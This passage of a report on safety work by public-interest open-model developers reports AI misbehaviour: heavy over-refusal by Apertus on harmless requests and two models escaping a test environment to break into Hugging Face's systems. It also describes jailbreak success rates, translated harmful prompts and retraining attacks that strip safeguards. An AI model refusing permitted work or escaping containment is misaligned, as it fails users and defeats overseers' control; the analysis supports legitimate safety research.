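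LAION is too confident in calling 2,236 a strict upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse material. Its reason is that many of the links no longer work, but it compared cryptographic hashes, which miss resized copies, and no list includes an image that nobody has reported. Thiel's classifiers had found new images that outside experts then verified. The broader filters were therefore a sensible precaution, even though nearly all of what they removed was probably legal.

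LAION could repair its dataset but not the models that other developers had trained on it. Thiel praised the clean-up and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of them, an old version of Stable Diffusion, remained easy to download until the company Runway ML removed it the week Re-LAION-5B came out. Checking the links against the hash lists before releasing the dataset would have taken far less work, and LAION now recommends this check to anyone collecting images from the web.

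### Consent and privacy in Apertus

Website owners can tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone by posting a file called robots.txt. Dataset builders who respect these files usually follow the version that was in force when they copied the page. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2015 may therefore still be in the datasets. The Swiss team applied the newer instructions to the older copies as well:

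1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to its main sources, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. It downloaded the robots.txt file of every site it could still reach in January 2025.
3. Where a file blocked AI crawlers, it deleted the blocked text from all its copies, going back to 2013.
4. Where it couldn't find a file, it kept the text.

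This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. The last step favours the developer because it treats owners who have never heard of robots.txt as willing to have their text used.

The rule is harder to apply to images. EPFL extended it to them for Apertus 1.5, but only where a dataset records the page on which the image appeared. The team notes that it couldn't apply the rule to datasets that record only where an image is hosted. One large collection, MINT-1T, records the page for its web content, and excluding sites known to have opted out removed roughly 2% of the collection. For most of the sites, the team had no instructions on file and so didn't know what the owner wanted. Keeping only sites with instructions on file would have discarded about 96%.

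Opt-outs are also fully effective only if they come before training. The team built version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further. It could exclude a site's text from the new data if the owner had since opted out, but the model had already learned from the site's text in the old data. To honour a late opt-out fully, the team would have to retrain the model from scratch.

To protect privacy, the team searched for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced them with neutral markers. These all have a fixed format, so a simple program can find them with little computation, but it can't do the same for names, home addresses or diagnoses. The team also skipped mathematics and code, where the program would have flagged too many ordinary strings as personal details.

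For version 1.0, the Apertus team trained classifiers to score text in nine languages for bias, abuse and violence, and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each language. The training data covered more than 1,800 languages, so nearly all of them had no such filter, though the nine include most of the largest.

Its filtering of images is weaker. EPFL blocked downloads from risky sites, mainly to protect the Swiss supercomputing centre, whose other scientists could have lost access to parts of the internet if websites had blocked its address. The team acknowledges that this isn't a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content, and that it otherwise relied on each dataset publisher's own filtering. LAION had also filtered the data it published, and its filters failed. A public project that downloads hundreds of millions of images has good reason to check them against the hash lists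 itself.

The Swiss team behind Apertus has at least described its training data unusually clearly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) graded the training-data summaries that developers publish under European law and gave Apertus the highest marks, 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The summary for SpeakLeash's Polish model Bielik scored 88% and 71%.

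### Training a model not to recite

A model that has read a passage many times may be able to repeat it word for word, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a small change to training that makes such repetition harder. The Swiss team used a version of it for Apertus.

In ordinary pretraining, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave the correct token a low probability. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

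loss = −(1/N) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model gave it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the program skips it, and N is the number of tokens that count.

Suppose the text is "the key is under the blue pot", and the model gives the last four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The ordinary loss for those words is 1.27, and much of it comes from the low probability of "blue". If the training program leaves "blue" out of the loss, the average over the other three words is 0.92, and the model isn't trained to predict "blue" at that point. The word is still in the input when the model predicts "pot", so very little context is lost. If someone later prompts the model with "the key is under the", it may produce another word, such as "old", and its output then departs from the original text.

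The program must skip the same token every time a passage appears, or the model would learn it from another occurrence. It therefore chooses which tokens to skip using a hash of the preceding 50 tokens, which is the same whenever those tokens are the same. For Apertus, it skipped about one token in 50. A 500-token passage would have about ten gaps, and a model with a 50% chance of guessing each one would guess all ten correctly about once in a thousand attempts.

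To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. They then gave the finished model 500 tokens from a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original text. The table shows results for Apertus 70B when it always output the most likely token. The overlap score, Rouge-L, measures how many tokens the two texts share in the same order, even if other tokens come between them. A perfect copy scores 1.

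| Times the passage appeared in training | Overlap score | Longest exact match, as a share of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.184 | 1.1% |
| 16 | 0.184 | 1.0% |
| 128 | 0.188 | 1.3% |

After training on a book 128 times, the model could reproduce barely more of it than of a book it had not been trained on. But a model that always chooses the most likely token tends to fall into loops, which could lower the overlap with the original text even if the model had memorized it. The team therefore repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The output was much more varied, and the overlap stayed at about 0.18.

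The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 had an overlap of 0.7 or more, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many websites carry these texts with different line breaks or spacing. A single extra line break changes the hash, so the program skips different words in each version, and the model can fill the gaps in one copy from another. Song lyrics and news agency stories, whose owners are among the people most likely to object, probably have the same problem because many sites copy them too.

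The goldfish loss also protects short secrets poorly. If the program skips 2% of tokens, it has about an 82% chance of skipping none in a ten-token phone number. Apertus therefore still depends on removing personal details from the data, and the search for fixed formats misses some of them.

The safeguard is still cheap. The program skipped about 0.3 trillion of Apertus's 15 trillion tokens, so the team used 2% of its computing on predictions that did not train the model. At the rental prices used earlier for Apertus 70B, that computing would cost roughly $240,000 to $360,000. Hans and colleagues found little or no effect on models' scores in other tests.

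### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

None of the filters the Swiss team describes for version 1.0 targets dangerous science. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing that material before pretraining could make a model safer. EleutherAI, a small nonprofit, did the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It is one of the clearest cases of such an organization contributing to safety research that is also relevant to large companies.

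The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in how their data was filtered and, in some cases, in extra safeguards added afterwards. To avoid creating anything hazardous, the researchers measured knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, such as facts about how viruses spread.

The team began filtering with a list of suspicious terms that another language model had drawn up from about 24,000 scientific documents. Any document with fewer than two of these terms was kept, so a simple word search cleared about 92% of the pretraining data. The strong version of the filter removed everything else. The weak version did the same for most of training, but in the final phase a classifier judged what the suspicious documents were about. This cut the share of documents removed in that phase from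 9.4% to 5%, which suggests that nearly half of what the word list caught was harmless.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost nearly $6,000 at $2 an hour. Apertus was trained on about 27 times as much text, so filtering it at the same rate would take about 79,000 GPU-hours, a little over 1% of the main run for the 70-billion-parameter model. The total cost would be higher because someone would have to make and check word lists in many languages.

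On the standard multiple-choice test, a model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version that never shows the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

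The team then tried to restore the knowledge, as someone who had downloaded the model might. It trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text broke the rival safeguard but didn't restore the removed knowledge in the filtered models. This resistance matters for a developer like the Swiss team, which wants people to adapt its model and can't check each adaptation.

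O'Brien and colleagues don't claim this would stop a determined attacker. Their own attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so computing power isn't much of an obstacle. They think finding the right text would be harder, since the fairly harmless dataset and tests they used cost their makers more than $200,000. Someone who already had a good collection of dangerous papers could get further, but would also need the model less.

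The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. When the researchers gave them a scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text. An AI agent that can search the web could find such papers by itself, so filtering protects least where the information is already easy to find. The researchers point out that a person could search for that information without the model's help.

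Filtering training data seems to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge but not from behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which removing toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to talk into misbehaving. They suggest that a model needs precise facts found in few documents to help with a dangerous virus, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or too compliant. It may also need examples of abuse to recognise what it should refuse. If they are right, Apertus's toxicity filter may improve safety less than a filter for dangerous biology would.

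The researchers tested small models that couldn't hold a conversation, and they used a proxy for the real danger. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Still, a public-interest developer that is already planning a pretraining run can reasonably spend an extra 1% on a safeguard that lasts this long.

### What lawful and filtered data costs in ability

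The loss of ability that Leslie Teo of AI Singapore attributes to full openness depends on how strict a developer's data rules are. Apertus's Swiss developers removed 4% to 8% of the text under their opt-out rule, and discarded far more because it was badly written or uninformative. In 20 major languages, they kept only the best third of documents for most of the training run and the best tenth towards the end. In the first stage of pretraining, the 70-billion-parameter model used only 5 trillion of the roughly 8.6 trillion tokens available.

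Honouring opt-outs probably removed only a small share of Apertus's training data. The loss in quality may have been greater, because the sites that block AI crawlers could include newspapers and reference works that are better than the average web page. The 8% figure doesn't measure quality.

A stricter developer could use only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of such text, or some 2 trillion tokens at about four bytes per token, with contributors from EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and several universities. That is plenty for a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, but less than half of what Ai2 used for Olmo 3 32B and about a seventh of what the Swiss team used for Apertus. A developer of a larger model would have to repeat the text several times or relax the rule.

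A developer can apply different rules to different kinds of data. The Swiss team took openly licensed code from the Common Pile for the last stage of pretraining, and relied on opt-outs for ordinary web pages. This makes sense because programmers often attach a licence to their code, while few people attach one to a web page. A team working in a smaller language would probably find it much harder to use only openly licensed text, since it has less text of any kind to choose from.

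Filtering out dangerous science affects fewer people, but it could affect them badly. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of their general-knowledge tests because those subjects overlap too much with the removed material. EPFL's researchers build medical models on Apertus, and users of those models might well ask about viruses. A developer could limit the damage by using the classifier throughout training instead of the word list alone. A hospital could also put relevant papers in the prompt, because a filtered model can still use a virology paper it is given.

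## Safety training and testing on a small budget

Even a developer that keeps dangerous material out of its training data still has to teach the model, in post-training, what to do when someone asks it for a phishing email. This training costs little, but it takes much more effort to check that it worked in every language and against people who try to get around it.

### Teaching a model what to refuse

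Developers can easily train a model to refuse everything that sounds dangerous, but users would find it irritating. It might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process, which means stopping a program. Developers therefore train on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on similar-sounding harmless requests paired with useful answers.

Ai2 included about 86,000 safety prompts among the 2.25 million it used to teach the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to reason, just under 4%. Most came from two collections that Ai2 helped build. WildJailbreak, which supplied 40,000, contains harmful requests disguised as stories, role-play and other things, along with harmless requests in similar disguises. WildGuardMix supplied almost 37,000. The rest came from CoCoNot, which covers requests that a model shouldn't comply with for other reasons, such as questions nobody could answer. DeepSeek's R1 model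 generated the reasoning and answers, so Ai2 didn't have to pay people to write them.

Developers usually follow this with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Ai2 and the Swiss team behind Apertus both use a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which in its basic form minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁/r₁) − log(p₂/r₂)])

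Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model now gives to the better and worse answers, and r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start, p₁/r₁ and p₂/r₂ are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a polite refusal and halves that of a harmful answer, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1. Since nothing in the formula concerns safety, whether the model becomes safer or just refuses more often depends on which answers the developer marks as better.

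Developers also need a way to count both kinds of mistake across thousands of answers. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced Ai2's free tool for this, a small language model built on one of Mistral's. Given a request and an answer, it classifies whether each is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Other researchers still use it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, relied on WildGuard to count refusals and on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts as a test.

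WildGuard does better on some tests than on others. *HoloAegis* (2026) scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It got 0.98 on XSTest, a set of requests that are easy to misjudge, but only 0.79 on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. *HoloAegis* also presents a rival filter that did much better than WildGuard on HarmBench but much worse on XSTest, so a developer that relied on either filter alone would miss a lot.

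### How Olmo compares

On Ai2's own safety tests, fully open models scored about as well as open-weight models from companies. Ai2 combines the tests into one score out of 100. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 68.8, almost the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B at 69.0. Olmo 3.1 scored 83.6, slightly above the newer Qwen 3 VL 32B. K2-V2, a larger model from another public-interest developer, MBZUAI, had the highest score in the comparison, 88.5.

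Olmo's 15-point safety improvement came from another 21 days of reinforcement learning, which Ai2 ran to improve reasoning and instruction following. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra training would have cost about $226,000. Training meant to improve general capabilities may therefore also bring some safety gains, though a developer could hardly count on them.

The best outside test of Olmo covers many more languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produced versions of 200 harmful HarmBench requests in 60 languages. Because a well-trained language model tends to refuse to translate such requests, they had a model replace the harmful words with labelled blanks, translate the harmless sentence that was left, and fill the blanks in the new language. They also filled the same blanks with harmless words to create matching harmless requests, and wrapped some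 of the harmful requests in ten known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

The table shows how often each model gave harmful help, and how often it refused the harmless requests. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Harmful help, original English | Harmful help, translated | Harmful help, with a jailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
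| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 30.9% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 31.8% |

Olmo looks safer than Gemma and Llama on the original English requests, but it is the least safe model in the table when the requests are translated. Size doesn't explain this, because Qwen3.5 is smaller and almost never gave harmful help. Ai2 trained Olmo mainly on English, and the model's refusals don't seem to carry over reliably to other languages.

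All three researchers also work on Apertus, and Schlag is one of its leaders, so the test is independent for Olmo but not for Apertus. Another AI model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, judged the answers. Human reviewers checked a sample of the requests in 11 languages and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some refusals in the last column were probably reasonable.

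A weak model can also look safe because it is incompetent. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced copyrighted song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. The researchers dropped those questions from their results. A developer whose model is weak in some languages should check that the model understood a request before counting a useless answer as safe.

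Neuwinger and colleagues released their training data, and their experiments suggest that small developers could close much of the language gap. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on this data, its rate of harmful help across the 60 languages fell from 21.5% to 2.9%. The improvement extended to languages missing from the training data. But the model then refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 76%.

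### How the Swiss charter enters training

The Swiss team set out the values it wants Apertus to follow in the Swiss AI Charter, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues published with the first version of the model in 2025. In the preamble, the team bases the principles on Switzerland's constitutional values, its democratic traditions and respect for human dignity, and promises to revise them with public participation.

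A published document has no effect on a model until someone turns it into training. For Apertus 1.5, EPFL describes a short final stage for this:

1. Apertus answers a prompt, usually one that raises a safety question.
2. A judge model reads the answer and the charter, then writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely.
3. Apertus recalculates how likely each word fragment of its answer would be if it had seen that advice.
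4. Training shifts the model towards those probabilities when it sees only the original prompt, so that it behaves as if it had already received the advice.

This took 8,354 prompts and two hours on 128 chips, or 256 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour it would cost about $500.

The judge was Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, so a company's model interpreted the Swiss charter. The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. The resulting model followed the charter better, winning 73% of comparisons instead of 67%, but scored about 3% lower in mathematics, so the team chose Qwen. That choice is defensible for a general-purpose model, but it weakens the claim that the model's values are fully open, because outsiders can't inspect Qwen's training data.

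Only the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 went through this stage. The team left it out of the 70-billion-parameter version because it seemed to make that model worse at mathematics in trials. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in how two training runs had set up the tokenizer. With the error fixed, the stage raised the larger model's charter score by only 2.4%, after ordinary preference training had already raised it by 21 points.

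Apertus became much more cautious during training. On the hard questions in OR-Bench, a set of requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless, the smaller model refused 3.6% after learning from example answers and 81.5% by the end of training. For the larger model, the rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the increase came from preference training, in which a Qwen model again did much of the judging and may have passed on some of its own caution. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of OR-Bench's questions really are harmful. Even if the smaller Apertus refused all of those, it also refused about 77% of the harmless ones. They measured a refusal rate below 5% for Llama 3.1 8B on the whole set.

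The extra caution gives little protection against a determined user. In EPFL's version of HarmBench, the smaller Apertus gave harmful help with only 1.3% of direct requests, but with 31.5% of requests that used a human-written jailbreak. Version 1.5 also produced more toxic text than version 1.0 on a multilingual test, scoring 7.9% instead of 4.7% for the smaller model and 7.0% instead of 3.7% for the larger one. A canton that wants help with routine letters may be more bothered by refusals of ordinary questions. Neuwinger and colleagues' training data could help with that too, since it cut the smaller model's refusals of harmless requests from 23% to 6%, though it again made the model somewhat worse at mathematics.

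### Safety in Southeast Asian languages

AI Singapore tests models with its own suite, described in *SEA-HELM* (2025). The safety part checks whether a model can recognise toxic text in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. The suite grew out of an earlier one, *BHASA* (2023), which used collections of hate speech and abusive language in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese.

A model that does well on this test could help to moderate a Thai web forum. But recognising abuse is a different skill from refusing to write it, and the test doesn't cover requests for help with crimes or weapons. A good SEA-HELM score would therefore be weak evidence that SEA-LION refuses harmful requests. Its refusals probably vary between versions, because the base models differ and further training can weaken any safety training the original model had. *SEA-HELM* calls toxicity detection the first of many planned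 safety tasks.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) is a later, broader test with 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers, all approved by native speakers. It covers local taboos and ways of expressing harm. Safety filters that did well in English consistently did worse on it. AI Singapore could run each new SEA-LION through this test without writing its own prompts.

### What large companies do that small developers mostly don't

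Large companies commonly test new models for dangerous abilities, pay experts to attack them, watch how people use them, and respond when something goes wrong. Small developers do much less of this, for different reasons in each case.

**Tests for dangerous abilities.** The Swiss team has people check whether each version it is considering for release gives useful help with weapons, cyberattacks or child sexual abuse. A single serious risk can block the release. Because anyone can remove a published model's refusals, the team also tests copies with the refusals already removed and gives those copies to outside evaluators. It keeps the detailed criteria private, since they could help an attacker, and provides its report on request.

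The Swiss team hasn't published a threshold that outsiders could hold it to. It also relies on its own judgement that Apertus is too limited to be very dangerous, and EPFL says this limited ability, rather than refusal training, is the main defence against misuse. That is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the larger Apertus scored 56.7%, almost the same as Llama 3.3 70B. The score is hard to interpret because O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can get 46% on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. A better test would need specialists, so money is part of the explanation too.

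Money is the main obstacle to having experts attack a model over long conversations, as Tan and colleagues point out, and a grant for one training run doesn't solve the problem for long. Neuwinger and colleagues used AI models instead of human attackers because native speakers are expensive and slow to recruit for such unpleasant work. Their method covers 60 languages, but each test prompt is a single message, while a human expert can see how the model reacts and change tactics over a long conversation.

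More money wouldn't help much with monitoring. Ai2 could look for misuse of Olmo in its web playground, but not among downloaded copies. Hiring a monitoring team would make sense only for a developer with a large service of its own.

**Incident response.** The Swiss team can't replace a faulty model for all users at once, the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But people who download Apertus 1.5 must accept its usage policy, which also gives the team a way to send them updates. After version 1.0 came out, users reported a problem that the team's tests had missed. The model sometimes got stuck repeating itself in long conversations, especially when the language changed. The team added an automatic check for repetition and released version 1.5 about ten months after version 1.0. Keeping staff on call would shorten the delay, but users would still have to install the fix.

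### Shared tools, outside hosts and volunteers

Small developers can avoid writing most of their testing software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, gives away Inspect, a program for testing models. A tester supplies the questions, the steps the model should go through and a rule for scoring the result, and can then run the same test on any model. Sharing tests also makes results easier to compare, since two developers can use the same questions.

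A very basic safety test needs hardly any equipment. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes a test that ran 100 harmful requests in six languages on an ordinary desktop-class computer in about two hours, using free models to translate the requests and judge the answers. The model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and such a small test would miss rare failures, but even a volunteer project could run one before every release.

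Outside hosts can provide some of the missing monitoring and collect complaints. In September 2026 the Apertus team announced a partnership with Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). People using Proton's assistant, Lumo, can choose Apertus 1.5 and send the researchers feedback, while Proton's encryption keeps their chats private. Schlag said feedback from real use was the one thing open models had lacked.

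Volunteers are likely to report invented facts, rude replies and unnecessary refusals. The reports of refusals would be especially useful because Apertus refuses so often. Someone who got help with a cyberattack has no reason to report it, and the encryption makes past chats hard to search. Lumo can therefore replace part of a company's product research, but very little of its search for misuse.

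Other users report problems on GitHub, Hugging Face or Discord. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that people on Hugging Face tend to gather around a new model and then move on to the next one. There may be nobody left to report a fault that appears only after months of use.

### What a basic safety programme would cost

Suppose a nonprofit is training a new 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 5.5 trillion tokens, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3, and wants a basic safety programme for one release. Ai2 put the cost of training Olmo 3 at $2.75 million. The estimate below assumes $2 per GPU-hour and $300,000 a year per staff member, along with day rates and the numbers of people, trial runs and attacks.

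| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 2 people for a year | $600,000 |
| Specialists in biology and cyberattacks | 60 days at $1,500 | $90,000 |
| Native speakers to check answers | 10 languages, 5 days each at $500 a day | $25,000 |
| Filtering dangerous biology from the data | 28,800 GPU-hours | $58,000 |
| Refusal training | 20 trial runs of 1,024 GPU-hours | $41,000 |
| Refusal tests in 60 languages | 20 tests of 1,200 GPU-hours | $48,000 |
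| Attempts to remove the safeguards by retraining | 50 attempts of 160 GPU-hours | $16,000 |
| **Total** | | **$878,000** |

The filtering estimate is scaled up from the 2,880 GPU-hours that O'Brien and colleagues needed to filter a tenth as much text. The estimate for refusal training is four times the computing used in the charter stage for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, because this model is four times as large. The testing estimate covers all of the roughly 216,000 prompts in Neuwinger and colleagues' HarmBench set. It assumes 10,000 tokens per answer, including the reasoning, a speed of 1,000 tokens a second per chip, and as much time to judge the answers as to generate them. The estimate for the retraining attempts is scaled up from an attack by O'Brien and colleagues that took 34 GPU-hours on a model about a fifth the size.

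The programme would cost about 32% as much as the final training run, but only a little over 3% of the roughly $26 million that the whole Olmo 3 project may have cost in computing and salaries.

Staff account for about four fifths of the cost, so a donor who offers only chips would leave most of this programme unfunded. Computing comes to $163,000, or 6% of the cost of the final run, and some of it would overlap with testing that the developer does anyway. Ai2 found that tests of all kinds took 10% to 20% of its computing while it developed its post-training methods. Universities may pay much less than $300,000 a person. At half that rate, the total would fall to $578,000, or 21% of the cost of the final run.

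The estimate leaves out monitoring and emergency response. Covering every hour of the week takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. At the same salary, that would add $1.5 million a year, more than half the cost of the final training run. A developer running a popular service would need to spend this every year, but it would be of little use to one that only publishes weights.

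## Whether publishing everything makes a model safer

A developer that can't afford much safety testing may hope that outsiders will do some of it. Ai2, in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), argues that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, instead of relying on the developer's assurances. For this to make models safer, four things have to be true:

1. Outsiders can inspect a fully open model in ways that they can't inspect other models.
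2. Researchers actually do so.
3. Someone fixes the problems they find.
4. The gain in safety is worth more than the control a developer loses by publishing the weights.

Researchers inspect Ai2's Olmo models, but examples of a model becoming safer as a result are much harder to find. Developers also lose control of a model once they publish it, and how much this matters depends on how capable the model is.

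### What outsiders can inspect

Tan and colleagues point out that when researchers study a closed model through an online service, the company that runs it can monitor their work and cut off their access, and the researchers often can't tell which version of the model they are testing. Published weights remove these problems. A researcher can keep the same file for years and examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers.

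The finished weights still don't show how the model came to behave as it does. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studied this in snapshots of a small model, OLMo 2 1B, from different points in pretraining. The test uses pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and a score of 0.5 means the model favours neither kind overall. The untrained model scored 0.46. The score reached 0.55 after 10,000 training steps and 0.59 after 66,200, so about 70% of the increase came in the first 15% of those steps. A developer that wanted to keep the model from learning stereotypes, instead of training them out later, would probably have to change the pretraining data. Someone with only the finished weights could have measured the final score but couldn't have seen when it rose.

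### What researchers found in Olmo

Ai2 lists several outside studies and says that a fully open model was "essential" in all of them. That is an exaggeration for at least one, a study of medical bias. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had an early Olmo model write 1,000 short descriptions of patients with sarcoidosis and 1,000 of patients with multiple sclerosis. The patients were women in 98% of the sarcoidosis descriptions and 94% of the multiple sclerosis descriptions, compared with about 64% and 76% of real patients in American studies.

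The researchers then looked for where the model represents a patient's gender. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the numbers it produced at one middle layer, and inserted an amplified version while the model was describing other patients. The model then described every patient as male, and the quality of its text was almost unchanged.

They used a similar technique on 1,000 hospital summaries that mentioned anxiety, making the model treat the same patient as male or female, or as Black or white. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and about 8 points more often for Black patients than for white ones. The racial gap varied a lot with the wording of the question. They chose Olmo because they couldn't inspect GPT-4's internals, but they used only Olmo's weights, so a company's open-weight model would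 have worked just as well.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) made more use of open training data in *Dated Data*. Developers usually state when a model's training data ends, and someone asking about tax law may assume the model knows it up to that date. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which month's text each model predicted best. One model, RedPajama, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 but best predicted versions from 2019.

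That test works without the training data, but to explain the result, Cheng and colleagues had to search nearly 4 trillion tokens from open datasets. They found that new collections of web pages contain many old copies of articles, and that the usual clean-up software misses near-duplicates. OLMo was only one of the models they tested. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) later tested OLMo 2 on 18 facts that change regularly and found that its answers didn't point clearly to any one year.

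The study that most clearly required full openness was about test scores. Developers try to remove benchmark questions from their training data by searching for matching text, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for questions with the same meaning, then had another AI model judge the closest matches. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and for every problem in another. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these matches. Preparing the text for the search took two days on eight H100 chips, which would cost less than $800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

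To see whether this matters, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded versions of murder-mystery puzzles from one half of a benchmark. On the other half, the model scored 11.4 points higher than a copy trained without those puzzles, partly because that copy got worse during training. Two Qwen models scored 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than their own comparison copies.

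Safety tests could have the same flaw. If a model's training data contains close copies of the test prompts, the model may refuse those prompts and still comply with other harmful requests. Outsiders can check for this in Olmo, but not in a model whose data is secret.

### Whether anyone fixed the problems

Ai2 did correct one mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for the final stage of Olmo 3 Instruct's training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think this was probably because the model had trained on the test. They report that the Olmo team has since fixed the error. The fix should make later scores more accurate, but there is no sign that Ai2 retrained the model, and the error hadn't made Olmo dangerous.

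None of these studies seems to have made a released model safer. The LAION-5B clean-up is a better example of inspection leading to a fix, though it repaired only the dataset.

Outsiders can also repair a model, as Neuwinger and colleagues did when they retrained a small Olmo model to refuse harmful requests in many languages. They needed only the weights, and people who download the original don't get the repair.

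Inspection probably helps later models more, including other developers' models. Anyone who trains on web pages can use what Cheng and colleagues learned about old copies of those pages. This benefit is hard to trace because a developer that improves its data need not say which paper prompted the change.

Openness can also make a careful developer look worse than a secretive one. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the contamination in Olmo's data only because Ai2 had published the data, so they warn readers not to assume that it is unusually contaminated. They call this a "perverse incentive against transparency". A funder that compared developers' published faults without allowing for differences in openness would favour those that hide their data.

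### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer can't recall published weights, and people who download them can remove the model's safeguards with further training. In comments to a US government agency, written when GPT-4 was its main model, OpenAI said it had stopped malicious users from using its models to help with cyberattacks. It said this would have been impossible if those users had been running the models on their own machines.

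Open models also tend to get less safety work before release, as Tan and colleagues concede. Outside inspection can't fully make up for this, because outsiders usually see a model only after the developer has published it, too late for a serious finding to stop the release. Marin is a partial exception because it trains its models in public.

Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee control either. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings discusses the incident in its case for open weights. It accepts that open-weight models lack the guardrails of closed ones, but adds that those guardrails can stop defenders from using a model to find and repair security holes.

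Publishing everything is probably worth it for the models that public-interest developers make today. The safety gains from inspection have been modest, but the added danger is also small because attackers can already download far more capable models. That would change if a public-interest developer's model were the most capable one available for download.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

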